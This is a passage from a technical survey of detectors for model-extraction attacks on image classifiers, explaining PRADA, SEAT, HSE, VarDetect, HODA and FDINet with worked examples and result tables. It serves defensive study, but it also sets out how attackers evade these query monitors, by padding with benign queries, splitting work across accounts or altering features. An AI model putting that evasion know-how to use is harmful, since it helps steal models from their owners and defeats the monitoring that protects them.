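A defender sees drift as a difference between the mix of queries in an early traffic window and the mix in a later one. Users' queries also change over time, so the defender has to know how quickly they normally do. Drift can also make a detector's training data outdated. *SAME* points out that a detector trained on example outliers performs poorly when these differ from the attacker's real queries. Images from an early stage of an attack may be poor examples of those from a later stage.

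### Hard cases

**Uniform noise** consists of images in which every value is random. Each image is plainly unusual, but the distances between images form a smooth bell curve, without the spikes that fixed steps produce. The squared difference between two random values from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so two noise images with 3,072 values are about $\sqrt{3072/6} \approx 22.6$ apart, with a standard deviation of only about 0.24. Juuti's group used noise to simulate benign clients, and PRADA did not flag it.

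As a car approaches a road sign, its camera photographs the sign repeatedly. Every frame is a real photograph of the kind the model is meant for, but successive frames are very similar. Juuti's group simulated this with 207 sequences of 30 pictures each, and PRADA raised many false alarms at its stricter settings. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes the same problem for surveillance cameras when a detector relies on similarity alone.

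Lee and colleagues, who study searches for adversarial examples rather than model stealing, suggest looking at the model's answers as well as the queries. An attacker chooses each new query based on earlier answers, so the soft labels should be correlated over time. They expect the soft labels of ordinary video frames to be independent of each other. That seems doubtful for the car, since the model probably becomes steadily more confident as the sign gets larger. A detector would still make fewer false alarms if it could distinguish similarity caused by a slowly changing scene from similarity caused by the attack.

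Describing unnatural queries as "unlike real data" is too vague, because an attacker can use real photographs of the wrong subject. *Adaptive Misinformation* gives the example of an attacker who sends cat photographs to a classifier of dog breeds. These images are unusual among photographs of dogs but not among photographs in general. They need not be related to each other either, and the paper says that surrogate datasets do not produce correlated queries. A curious user might send one cat photograph, but thousands of them would be an unusual mix of queries for this classifier.

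Images from a pretrained generator can look ordinary one by one. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* describes attackers who use harmless prompts to get images from public services such as Stable Diffusion. If they make each image separately, there is no reason to expect unusual distances between the images. The mix of images may still differ from that of real photographs. The substitute models that Oliynyk's group trained on such images did much better on synthetic images than on real ones, so the two kinds evidently differ systematically.

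DiMEx also uses a pretrained generator, but it sends a "cloud" of variations around each promising image, and these variations are linked much like the frames of a video.

Thesia and Suthar look instead for queries that drift in one direction. They represent each query by the target's internal features and measure the cosine of the angle between successive steps from one query to the next. The cosine is 1 if two steps point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. They assume that ordinary users send independent queries, so they expect the cosine to average near 0 for those users and to be positive for an attacker who is gradually improving the queries.

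The expected value for users is wrong. If queries are independent, the cosine between consecutive steps averages about −0.5, because a step to an extreme image usually precedes a step back. Let $h_t$ be the features of query $t$ and $\sigma^2$ their total variance. The steps $h_t - h_{t-1}$ and $h_{t+1} - h_t$ share the term $h_t$ with opposite signs, so their inner product averages $-\sigma^2$, while the squared length of each step averages $2\sigma^2$.

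The images within one DiMEx cloud are independent variations on the same base image, so the steps between them should also average about −0.5. Only moves from one cloud to the next could produce a positive drift. The detector did hinder DiMEx in Thesia and Suthar's own test, but the published algorithm gives a clearer reason to expect clusters of similar images than a steady drift.

| Queries | Unusual inputs? | Unusual relations? | Unusual mix? |
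|---|---|---|---|
| JBDA images | Yes on MNIST, less clearly on photographs | Yes, fixed steps | Yes, many versions of a few seeds |
| DFME images | Yes | Yes, near-identical pairs | Yes, and it changes |
| Uniform noise | Yes | No | Yes, because every image is odd |
| Camera frames of one road sign | No | Only compared with unrelated photographs | No, if cameras are normal customers |
| Cats sent to a dog classifier | Only compared with dogs | No | Yes |
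| House numbers with five digits missing | No | No | Yes |
| Stable Diffusion images from separate prompts | Not to the eye | No | Probably |
| DiMEx images | Not to the eye | Yes, clouds of variations | Probably |

### From informative to detectable

Juuti's group begin their case for detection with two observations: stealing a model takes several queries, and the attacker makes or selects those queries to extract as much information as possible. They therefore expect the queries to have a characteristic distribution that differs from that of benign queries. Spelled out in full, the argument needs five premises:

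1. Copying a model takes many queries.
2. The attacker chooses queries for what the answers reveal about the model, and users choose theirs for other reasons.
3. As a result, the attacker's queries differ from users' queries as inputs, in their relations or in their mix.
4. Users' queries are consistent enough for the defender to know what is normal.
5. The defender measures the property that differs, and sees enough of the attacker's queries together to notice.

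If all five hold, the defender can detect the attack without flagging many users.

The wrong-subject photographs cast doubt on premise 2. The simplest version of *Knockoff Nets* draws its photographs at random, so the attacker does not choose them for the information they would reveal about the model. The defender may still notice the unusual mix of photographs, but only because the attacker lacked better data.

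This points to a weakness in the step from premise 2 to premise 3, because informative queries are not necessarily strange. On hard tasks, the most useful queries are often the most ordinary. Truong et al. blended CIFAR-10 images with house numbers or handwritten digits, and the copy of their CIFAR-10 model became less accurate as the digfit images made up more of the blend. In the attacks covered so far, the queries look unnatural mainly because the attacker has too little real data. The argument is therefore strongest against attackers who have to invent their inputs and much weaker against those with good data.

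Pretrained generators threaten premise 3 for the same reason, since they supply realistic images to attackers who have none. They also weaken premise 1, because an attacker can then use tens of thousands of queries instead of millions, though that is still a lot for one customer. When the queries are house numbers with missing digits, the defender can detect only the unusual mix of digits. An attacker who sent all ten digits in the usual proportions would remove that difference too.

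The camera frames threaten premise 4, because a defender who has only seen unrelated photographs will mistake a car's frames for an attack. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, note that detectors of near-copies assume natural images are well spread out. They count JBDA images among the highly similar queries that such detectors can catch. But whether a distance of 2.8 or 5.5 is small depends on how far apart users' images normally are, and a threshold that suits a photo service may be useless for a video service.

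Text services face a similar difficulty. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) found that ordinary chat users also act in coordinated ways. For example, students with the same homework deadline ask about the same problems, and a customer who tests a model from several accounts can look just like someone copying it.

Noise is a problem for premise 5, because a detector that checks only the shape of the distance distribution will accept it even though it looks nothing like a photograph. Attackers who use many accounts are also a problem, because each account may contain too few queries to reveal a pattern. Pooling the accounts helps only if the combined queries still differ from ordinary traffic. Khilar notes that attackers who pass on real users' requests may send queries with the same distribution as ordinary traffic, in which case no test of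 the queries alone can tell the two apart.

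## Detecting attacks by the distances between queries

PRADA, the detector that Juuti and colleagues published alongside their attacks, measures how far each new query lies from the same client's earlier queries, without considering what the query looks like. It raises an alarm when the distribution of these distances stops forming a bell curve.

The distance between two points picked at random in a bounded space, such as a cube, almost follows a *normal distribution*, or bell curve. Images also lie in a bounded space because pixel values have upper and lower limits. Juuti's group expect an ordinary user's queries to be spread through this space in a natural and consistent way. An attacker who makes new images by taking steps of a fixed size controls the distances between them, so some distances occur far too often and create spikes in the bell curve.

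### What PRADA stores

For each client, PRADA keeps one list of distances, $D$. It also keeps a *growing set* $G_c$ of stored queries for each class $c$, with a threshold $T_c$ that decides which queries are worth storing. When a query $x$ arrives and the target model assigns it to class $c$, the detector does the following:

1. If $G_c$ is empty, it stores $x$ there and records no distance.
2. Otherwise, it finds the distance to the nearest stored query of that class, $d_{\min}(x) = \min_{y \in G_c} \lVert x - y\rVert$, and adds it to $D$.
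3. If $d_{\min}(x)$ is greater than $T_c$, it also stores $x$ in $G_c$. It then resets $T_c$ to the mean minus one standard deviation of the distances recorded for the stored queries, unless this would lower the threshold.
4. Once $D$ holds more than 100 distances, it tests whether they look normal.

The threshold saves memory because PRADA does not store queries very close to one it has already stored. In simulations, each client sent 6,000 queries, and PRADA stored between 1,804 and 3,374 of them, using 1 to 30 megabytes per client. Juuti's group consider this reasonable for a server with a few hundred simultaneous clients, but a million clients at 30 megabytes each would need 30 terabytes.

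### Six queries

Suppose each query is a point with two values, and the target has two classes, A and B. The fifth and sixth queries imitate JBDA. The fifth adds 0.05 to both values of the third, and the sixth adds 0.05 to both values of the fifth.

| Query | Point | Class | Distance added to $D$ | Stored? | $T_A$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.10, 0.10) | A | none | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | (0.40, 0.50) | A | 0.50 | Yes | 0 |
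| 3 | (0.70, 0.10) | A | 0.50 | Yes | 0.10 |
| 4 | (0.90, 0.90) | B | none | Yes, for class B | 0.10 |
| 5 | (0.75, 0.15) | A | 0.07 | No | 0.10 |
| 6 | (0.80, 0.20) | A | 0.14 | Yes | 0.10 |

PRADA assigns the first point of a class a distance of 0 when it calculates the threshold. After the third query, the distances for class A are therefore 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.33 and their standard deviation is 0.24, so the threshold rises to about 0.10. The fifth query is only 0.07 from the third, so PRADA records the distance but doesn't store the point.

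This affects the sixth query. It is one step from the fifth, but the nearest stored point is the third, two steps away, so the recorded distance is 0.14. The calculation in step 3 would now give a threshold of 0.065, but PRADA keeps the existing threshold because it is higher. The six queries have produced four distances, 0.50, 0.50, 0.07 and 0.14. In a real attack with thousands of steps, the short distances would cluster at a few values.

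### Measuring the bell curve

Before each test, PRADA removes any distance more than three standard deviations from the mean. This prevents false alarms when a customer accidentally sends a few duplicates, but it can also remove the distances from an attacker's near-copies if they are rare.

PRADA then calculates the *Shapiro–Wilk statistic* for the remaining $n$ distances:

$$W = \frac{\big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, d_{(i)}\big)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (d_i - \bar d)^2}.$$

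Here $d_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest distance, $\bar d$ is the mean, and the constants $a_i$ come from the values that a sorted sample from a normal distribution would have on average. $W$ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 if the sorted distances are spaced like a normal sample.

With three distances, the constants are −0.707, 0 and 0.707. Distances of 4, 5 and 6 are evenly spaced, so $W = (0.707 \times 2)^2 / 2 = 1$. For 4, 4 and 6, the numerator is still 2, but the denominator is 2.67, so $W$ falls to 0.75. PRADA always tests more than three distances, but a repeated distance lowers $W$ in a larger sample too.

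The detector raises an alarm if $W$ is below a threshold $\delta$, which the defender sets using benign traffic. A higher $\delta$ makes the detector more sensitive. Juuti's group tried two other tests of normality and chose this one because it separated benign from attack queries most clearly.

PRADA tests only the shape of the distribution of distances between one client's queries, and it has no reference set. The survey by Zhao and colleagues mistakenly says that PRADA compares a user's queries with a reference set of benign ones using *maximum mean discrepancy*, a measure of how far apart two samples are. A different detector, in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021), does use that measure.

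### Are benign distances normal?

The geometric fact applies to the distance between two random points, but PRADA records the distance to the *nearest* of many stored points. Suppose the distances from a new image to the stored ones were independent draws from a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. The smallest of ten would average about 8.5, and the smallest of 1,000 about 6.8. Nearest distances shrink as the stored set grows, so the list $D$ mixes larger early values with smaller later ones. The smallest of many draws also has a lopsided distribution. The geometry therefore gives no strong reason to expect $D$ to follow a bell curve.

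The better support is empirical. Juuti's group plotted the distances for benign queries to a digit classifier and a traffic-sign classifier, and both histograms were close to normal. The fit depends on the data. On the MNIST digit model, they could set $\delta$ as high as 0.96 without a false alarm, but on GTSRB, the German traffic signs, they had to lower it to 0.87. The distances for Belgian traffic signs and for random noise were both closer to normal than those for the German signs the model was trained on. This is probably because GTSRB contains many photographs of the same physical sign, so even a random selection includes very similar images.

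Attack queries can also look normal. *D-ADD* repeated the *Knockoff Nets* attack by sending pictures of clothes to an MNIST model and CIFAR-100 photographs to a CIFAR-10 model. PRADA barely reacted even when CIFAR-100 images made up 30% of a mixture with CIFAR-10 images. The distances between real photographs aren't unusual just because their subjects are unrelated to the model's task.

### Attacks that PRADA caught and missed

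Juuti's group tested PRADA on four attacks: JBDA, two of their own (steps towards random classes, and random colour changes), and the line-search attack of Tramèr and colleagues. The table shows how many queries each attack made before the first alarm.

| Model and threshold | JBDA | Random classes | Random colours | Line search | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\delta = 0.95$ | 120 | 140 | not tested | 5,560 | 0.0% |
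| MNIST, $\delta = 0.96$ | 120 | 130 | not tested | 5,560 | 0.0% |
| GTSRB, $\delta = 0.87$ | 430 | missed | 550 | 5,020 | 0.0% |
| GTSRB, $\delta = 0.90$ | 430 | missed | 480 | 5,020 | 0.6% |
| GTSRB, $\delta = 0.94$ | 430 | 440 | 440 | 5,020 | 0.1%, without road-sign sequences |

PRADA detected the JBDA attacks when they switched from real images to synthetic ones. The attacks started with ten real images per class, which is 100 for MNIST and 430 for GTSRB. On MNIST, detection could hardly have come sooner, because PRADA needs 101 distances and the first query in each of the ten classes provides none.

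An attacker keeps whatever they learned before the alarm. With the improved training method that Juuti's group used, a substitute trained on only the 100 MNIST seeds agreed with the target on about 83% of digits. Stopping the attack at that point is more useful when the attacker wants to make adversarial examples. On MNIST, the random-class attack made the target return a chosen wrong class 6.5% of the time using only the seeds, compared with 39.3% after about 100,000 queries. On GTSRB, the rate rose from 16.9% to 84.8%.

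PRADA detected the line-search attack only after more than 5,000 queries. The attack starts with 5,000 random inputs, whose distances look normal, and then searches for the decision boundary. Juuti's group do not consider the delay a problem, because the attack copies deep networks badly. After 102,400 queries, its MNIST substitute agreed with the target on only 6.3% of the test set, less than random guessing would.

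The random-class attack went undetected on GTSRB at the two lower thresholds because its large step happened to make the distances between its images resemble those between users' traffic sign images.

### Road signs and noise

Raising $\delta$ to 0.94 exposed the random-class attack but caused many false alarms for one kind of benign client, a car camera that takes a sequence of pictures of each road sign. Pictures within a sequence are close together and pictures from different sequences are far apart, so the distances do not form a single bell curve.

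The 0.1% false-alarm rate at this threshold does not include these sequences. A defender protecting the traffic-sign model therefore has to choose between missing the random-class attack and flagging cars as attackers. Juuti's group acknowledge that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting. The higher threshold would work for a service that receives unrelated photographs, but recognizing signs from a moving car is an obvious use for this model.

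The false-alarm rates apply to blocks of queries rather than to clients. Besides the sequences, the researchers simulated 30 benign clients and divided each client's 6,000 queries into 120 blocks of 50. The rate is the share of blocks with at least one alarm, so a rate of 0.6% means about 0.7 flagged blocks per client on average. The alarms probably clustered in a few clients, since each test reuses the earlier distances, but a company that blocked customers after one alarm would still lose far more than 0.6% of them.

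Ten of the 30 benign clients sent only random noise, which Juuti's group included to show that PRADA doesn't depend on a particular kind of data. But few real customers would pay to classify noise, while an attacker might, since noise alone can be used to copy an SVHN model fairly well. PRADA would probably miss such an attack, and the miss would count as a success in this evaluation.

### The price of hiding

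Juuti's group also considered an attacker who knows the detector and its threshold, and who sends extra queries only to make the distances look normal. They estimated that this attacker would need 3 to 10 extra queries for each query in the original attack. A JBDA attack on MNIST with 1,600 queries would need 14,274 more.

These figures come from adding suitable distances to the list, without making images that would produce those distances. They are therefore lower bounds. Several simple ways of making such images failed to fool the detector.

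The extra queries matter much more for some attacks than for others. At Amazon's 2016 price, they would add about $1.43 to the MNIST attack. If the same multiples applied to a data-free attack with 20 million queries, the attacker would need at least 60 million more. An attacker with enough accounts could avoid the extra queries by dividing the attack among them, because PRADA analyzes each client's queries separately.

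### Counting similar pairs with SEAT

Pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two pictures look. In a black image of 28 × 28 pixels with a white vertical line one pixel wide, moving the line one column to the side switches 56 pixels between black and white, so the distance is $\sqrt{56} \approx 7.5$. Moving it to the opposite edge gives the same distance. A JBDA step of 0.1 alters the picture differently at every pixel, yet its distance is at most 2.8.

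Zhang, Chen and Wagner (2021), in *SEAT*, replaced pixel distance with a learned measure. Their *similarity encoder* is a network that turns each image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and learns to give similar-looking images similar codes. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes how to train such an encoder for a related detector, which looks for attackers searching for adversarial examples. The researchers replaced the last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier with one that outputs 256 numbers, then trained the network on pairs of images. It had to place a photograph close to an altered version that still showed the same thing, and place two different photographs far apart.

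SEAT adds *adversarial training*, which means training the encoder on images altered to mislead it. Once the encoder is ready, the detector works in three steps:

1. It converts every query to a code and stores the code.
2. It compares each new code with the stored ones. If the nearest is closer than a threshold, the two queries count as a similar pair.
3. It counts the pairs, and closes the account when there are too many.

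PRADA tests the shape of the whole distribution of distances, so an attacker can hide the spikes by adding other queries. SEAT counts pairs of similar queries, so adding unrelated ones doesn't lower the count.

*深度神经网络模型窃取检测方法* ("Methods for detecting the theft of deep neural network models"; 张, 2023), a set of lecture slides from the Beijing Institute of Technology, summarizes SEAT's results. Attackers who expanded a few real images into synthetic queries lost at least 29 accounts before they could finish. The error rate for normal users stayed below 0.05%. PRADA closed more accounts than SEAT when attackers did not try to hide, but SEAT was better against attackers who adapted to the detector.

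Counting pairs has its own weakness, as 张 points out, because the count never goes down. Suppose the limit is 50 pairs and one benign query in 1,000 resembles an earlier one by accident, as in the slides' example of photographs of twins. A benign customer would reach the limit after about 50,000 queries, and probably sooner, because a longer history offers more chances of a match. A car's camera would reach it almost at once, because consecutive frames look alike. Counting pairs per 1,000 queries would protect long-standing customers, but it would also let an attacker dilute the count again.

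The distance threshold involves a similar compromise. Lee and colleagues note that detectors of adversarial-example searches often have to require very high similarity to limit false alarms. Their method relaxes this requirement by also checking how the target's soft labels change over time. On streams that mixed benign and malicious queries, it detected essentially all attack sequences with a false-positive rate of 6%, while other leading detectors caught 97% of the sequences.

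### PRADA and SEAT on the same attacks

In *FDINet*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) compared their own detector with PRADA and SEAT. They made 50,000 queries with each of six attacks and divided each attack's queries into 100 batches of 500. The table shows the percentage of batches that each detector flagged for three of the attacks. *Knockoff Nets* used real images from a surrogate dataset, and DFME used a generator.

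| Task | Detector | JBDA | *Knockoff Nets* | DFME | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PRADA | 100 | 28 | 30 | 36 |
| | SEAT | 91 | 55 | 75 | 0 |
| GTSRB | PRADA | 97 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| | SEAT | 74 | 65 | 89 | 4 |
| CelebA (faces) | PRADA | 100 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| | SEAT | 89 | 0 | 79 | 0 |
| Skin cancer | PRADA | 98 | 28 | 23 | 1 |
| | SEAT | 69 | 62 | 81 | 2 |

PRADA flagged nearly every JBDA batch, as Juuti's group had found, but missed most batches from the other attacks. On CIFAR-10 it was useless against *Knockoff Nets* and DFME because it flagged benign batches more often than batches from either attack. Yao's group had chosen the threshold to give few false alarms on a separate set of benign images, so a threshold that works for one sample of users evidently may not work for another.

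PRADA's weak result on DFME is surprising at first, since DFME sends many near-identical pairs of queries to estimate slopes. Yao's group describe the attack queries as images made by a generator. If they left out the slightly shifted copies, the test lacked the pattern PRADA is most likely to detect, and the result would be little evidence of how well PRADA detects a complete DFME attack.

SEAT caught 75% to 89% of the DFME batches and 77% to 90% of those from DaST, the other generator attack. It also flagged more than half of the *Knockoff Nets* batches on three of the four tasks, even though unrelated photographs should form few similar pairs. On the fourth, a face dataset, it caught none. One possible explanation for the detections is that an encoder trained on one kind of image gives unfamiliar images similar codes, so SEAT would respond to unusual images as well as unusual relations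 between queries.

With batches of 50 queries, PRADA caught nothing and raised no false alarms, because it doesn't run its test until it has more than 100 distances. SEAT has no such minimum, but it caught at most 19% of the batches on three tasks and at most 43% on GTSRB. Both detectors need a fairly long history from the same client.

### The Hybrid Stateful Ensemble

Thesia and Suthar designed the *Hybrid Stateful Ensemble* (HSE) to detect DiMEx, their attack that searches for useful images inside Stable Diffusion. HSE combines a check on each query with a check on the direction in which successive queries move, but it doesn't measure the distances between them.

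The first check uses $N$ small models $S_1, \dots, S_N$, each trained on a different part of the target's training data. It measures the share of them that name the same top class as the target $f$:

$$C(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[S_i(x) = f(x)\big].$$

If two of five small models agree with the target, $C(x)$ is 0.4. HSE flags the query if $C(x)$ is below a threshold. DiMEx looks for images that the target is uncertain about, and Thesia and Suthar expect models trained on different data to disagree about these images. The models would probably also disagree about a customer's blurred photograph.

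A query that passes goes on to the drift check, which uses the cosines between successive steps in the target's internal features. If the cosines for the last $k$ queries are high enough overall, HSE flags the session.

Thesia and Suthar tested HSE against DiMEx on CIFAR-10. They compared it with PRADA and a filter based on nearest neighbours.

| Defence | Attack success | Loss of accuracy for users | Time per query |
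|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | none | 12.4 ms |
| Nearest-neighbour filter | 68.2% | 3.5% | 27.0 ms |
| PRADA | 61.2% | 2.1% | 45.1 ms |
| HSE, agreement check only | 55.4% | 0.8% | 13.8 ms |
| HSE, drift check only | 41.2% | 0.5% | 12.9 ms |
| HSE, both checks | 21.6% | 1.4% | 14.2 ms |

HSE reduced the attack's success far more than PRADA did and added less than 2 milliseconds to each query, compared with almost 33 for PRADA. The drift check contributed more than the agreement check.

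It is hard to tell how much of this would carry over to a real service. The paper doesn't define attack success or give a false-positive rate. It reports the loss of accuracy, but that doesn't show how many users HSE flagged. The test also covers only one dataset and one attack, which the same researchers designed, and it doesn't include an attacker who knew about the defence.

The drift check's strong result is also unexplained, because independent queries and the images within one DiMEx cloud should both give an average cosine of about −0.5. The paper does not report the cosines for users or attackers. Camera frames of an approaching road sign could well trigger the check too, since the target's features probably change steadily as the sign grows larger.

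## Detecting attacks by comparison with expected data

PRADA does not flag a stream of pure noise, but a defender with a description of normal inputs can easily reject noise. Several detectors therefore learn such a description, usually from the target model's training data, and measure how far the queries depart from it.

Some of these detectors test a batch of queries from one client, while others test each query separately and so have much less evidence.

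### Maximum mean discrepancy

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures how different two samples are. Comparing their averages is not enough, because very different samples can have the same average. MMD instead compares the points in pairs, using a *kernel*, a function that gives the similarity of two points. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

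which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. For samples $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and $y_1,\dots,y_m$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j).$$

The first two terms are the average similarities between points within each sample, and the third is twice the average similarity between points from different samples. If both samples come from the same distribution, these averages are about equal and the terms nearly cancel.

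Suppose users normally send the values 4 and 6, and $\sigma = 2$. The similarity of 4 and 6 is $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.607$, and each value has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the average similarity within this sample is 0.803. The table compares this sample with two new batches.

| New batch | Average value | Similarity within the batch | Similarity to the users' values | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
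| 5 and 7 | 6 | 0.803 | 0.743 | 0.35 |
| 1 and 9 | 5 | 0.500 | 0.184 | 0.97 |

The batch of 1 and 9 has the same average as the users' values, but its MMD is almost three times the other batch's.

*Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) formally defines MMD as the largest difference between a function's average values under two distributions, taken over a class of functions fixed by the kernel. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) explains that with a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Finite samples from the same distribution still differ slightly by chance, so a detector needs a threshold. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) set their threshold for text queries by comparing batches of benign traffic with each other.

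### VarDetect

VarDetect, which Pal and colleagues introduced in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, applies MMD to compressed descriptions of the queries instead of their pixels. It gets these descriptions from a *variational autoencoder*, which consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an image into a normal distribution over 32 latent numbers, with a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $s(x)$ for each. The decoder approximately reconstructs the image from a random draw from this distribution. Training normally rewards accurate reconstruction and pulls the latent distributions of all images towards a common centre.

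Pal's group use two centres. The target's training images go to a centre where every latent number is 0, and a set of artificial outliers goes to a centre where every number is 5. This part of the training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{training}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu(x),s(x)^2)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0,1)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu(x),s(x)^2)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(5,1)\big).$$

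The centres are $5\sqrt{32} \approx 28$ apart, and each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in any direction, so the clouds hardly overlap. The outliers are training images blended with random noise, so the defender needs no data beyond the training set.

Once the encoder is ready, VarDetect monitors each client as follows:

1. It keeps the client's latest 100 queries and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives.
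2. It encodes these queries and calculates the MMD between them and the encoded training images. To save time, it averages the MMD over 100 comparisons of 20 random queries with 20 random training images.
3. It raises an alarm if the result is above a threshold $\delta$.

A few odd queries change the result only slightly. Pal's group wanted this, because ordinary users sometimes send strange inputs too.

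The VarDetect experiments included three kinds of attacker. One sent uniform noise, one perturbed a limited number of real images as Papernot's group had done, and one sent photographs from ImageNet. The paper calls the noise "synthetic", but it did not come from a generator, so these experiments don't show how VarDetect handles attacks like DFME. Some benign users sent test images from the target's own classes, and others sent similar images from classes missing from its training data, such as unfamiliar traffic signs.

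The researchers tried thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.5. The table shows the highest one at which each kind of query still caused an alarm.

| Queries | FashionMNIST | GTSRB | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Perturbed real images | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Users with unfamiliar classes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Users with familiar classes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

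A threshold of 0.5 separates attackers from users on all three tasks, but the results are yes-or-no for each kind of query, not rates over many clients. To measure how well VarDetect protects a model, Pal's group used a threshold of 0.25, which would also flag customers who send images of unfamiliar kinds of clothing or traffic sign. They suggest adding such customers' images to the training set after a false alarm.

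In that experiment, VarDetect blocked each attacker at the first alarm. The next table gives the accuracy of the copies with and without this defence. Without it, attackers made 100,000 queries.

| Queries | FashionMNIST | GTSRB | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 25.3% → 7.6% | 69.1% → 5.2% | 50.7% → 14.6% |
| Perturbed real images | 84.7% → 75.5% | 90.4% → 54.1% | 71.1% → 41.4% |
| ImageNet photographs | 80.8% → 12.2% | 84.5% → 6.7% | 82.5% → 15.7% |

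(The undefended figures for ImageNet come from the paper's appendix. Its main table apparently prints the transfer rates of adversarial examples there by mistake.)

Blocking ruined the copies made with noise and photographs, but attackers who had real images still got a fairly good copy of the clothing model. Their first queries were unaltered images from the right distribution, so VarDetect had nothing to detect in them.

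### VarDetect in an outside test

*HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian et al., 2021) measured VarDetect's error rates on 10,000 simulated benign users and 10,000 attackers of each kind, with each user or attacker sending 100 or 500 queries. For a CIFAR-10 target, VarDetect detected every JBDA attacker after 100 queries, but only 0.7% of attackers who sent CIFAR-100 photographs and 17% of those who sent Tiny ImageNet photographs. It wrongly flagged 0.15% of benign users. With 500 queries, it detected 74% of the CIFAR-100 attackers and all of the Tiny ImageNet attackers, and wrongly flagged 0.13% of benign users.

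Larger batches make attacks easier to detect because chance differences between benign samples shrink. The researchers set the threshold just high enough to pass all of 40,000 benign batches from a separate set of images. The threshold fell from 0.283 for batches of 100 queries to 0.101 for batches of 500, so an attack that differs only slightly from normal traffic can exceed it.

HODA, a detector from Sadeghzadeh's group, describes normal inputs by how early in training the target learned to classify them. The defender saves 11 versions of the target during training. If versions 1 to 3 classify an image as a cat, a dog and a cat, and all later versions classify it as a dog, its label settled at version 4. Most CIFAR-10 test images settle early, but few attack images do. HODA compares a histogram of when the labels of a client's queries settled with the same histogram for normal images. It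 caught all the JBDA and surrogate-image attackers after 100 queries, with a false-positive rate of 0.02%. It needs no outliers, but every query has to go through 11 models, and the group did not test it on generator attacks.

### What it costs to get past VarDetect

Pal's group also considered attackers who mix their queries with harmless ones. At a threshold of 0.25, VarDetect caught attackers when attack queries made up 15% of the total, except for those sending ImageNet photographs to the traffic-sign model, who were caught at 25%. To stay below these shares, an attacker must send at least 4 to 6.7 times as many queries in total. On FashionMNIST, attackers went undetected when attack queries made up 5% of the total, but they had to send 20 queries for each useful one.

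In another test, the attacker had full access to the encoder and tried to alter images so that their codes would look benign. The attack failed at every setting tried. However, the formula printed in the paper increases the distance from the benign centre instead of reducing it. If the experiment used the formula as printed, the attack could hardly have succeeded, and its failure is not evidence that VarDetect is robust.

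### FDINet

FDINet, the detector by Yao and colleagues, compares queries with training images inside the target model. Every layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, called *features*. For each class, the defender chooses $K$ training images that the target classifies with high confidence. These are the *anchors*, $a_{c,1},\dots,a_{c,K}$. When the target assigns a query $x$ to class $c$, FDINet measures the distance to every anchor of that class at five layers:

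$$I_j^{\,l} = \lVert F^l(x) - F^l(a_{c,j})\rVert ,$$

where $F^l$ gives the features at layer $l$. CIFAR-10 has 100 anchors per class, so each query produces 500 distances. The other tasks use 20 anchors, which give 100 distances. Yao's group call this list the *feature distortion index*. A patchwork that the target confidently calls a truck may still have unusual features in the earlier layers. *D-ADD* also works with features, but it describes each class by a multivariate normal distribution instead of a set of anchors.

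A small network then labels each list as benign or malicious. Its benign examples are the target's training images, and its malicious examples come from an auxiliary dataset that the defender has to collect. FDINet raises an alarm if the share of queries labelled malicious in a batch exceeds the average share in benign validation batches by more than three standard deviations. For CIFAR-10 and batches of 50, this limit is 0.47, so 24 malicious labels trigger an alarm.

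The vote is essential because the small network also labels many benign queries as malicious, up to about 35% on CIFAR-10 and 44% on GTSRB. The table shows the percentage of 50-query batches that FDINet flagged.

| Task | JBDA | DFME | DaST | Surrogate images | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 100 | 98 | 80 | 1.7–4.1 |
| GTSRB | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| CelebA (faces) | 97 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 0–0.3 |
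| Skin cancer | 93 | 100 | 97 | 89 | 0 |

PRADA and SEAT missed most of these short batches. With 500 queries per batch, FDINet detected every batch from the two generator attacks with no false alarms, but JBDA detection stayed between 88% and 95%.

Yao's group estimate that an attacker who adds benign images to every batch would need 2.5 to 5.8 times as many queries in total. They also tried altering the queries to bring their features closer to those of real training images. On CIFAR-10, this cut detection of surrogate images to between 32% and 51%, but FDINet still caught every DFME batch. The alteration requires some of the target's training images, which a data-free attacker doesn't have.

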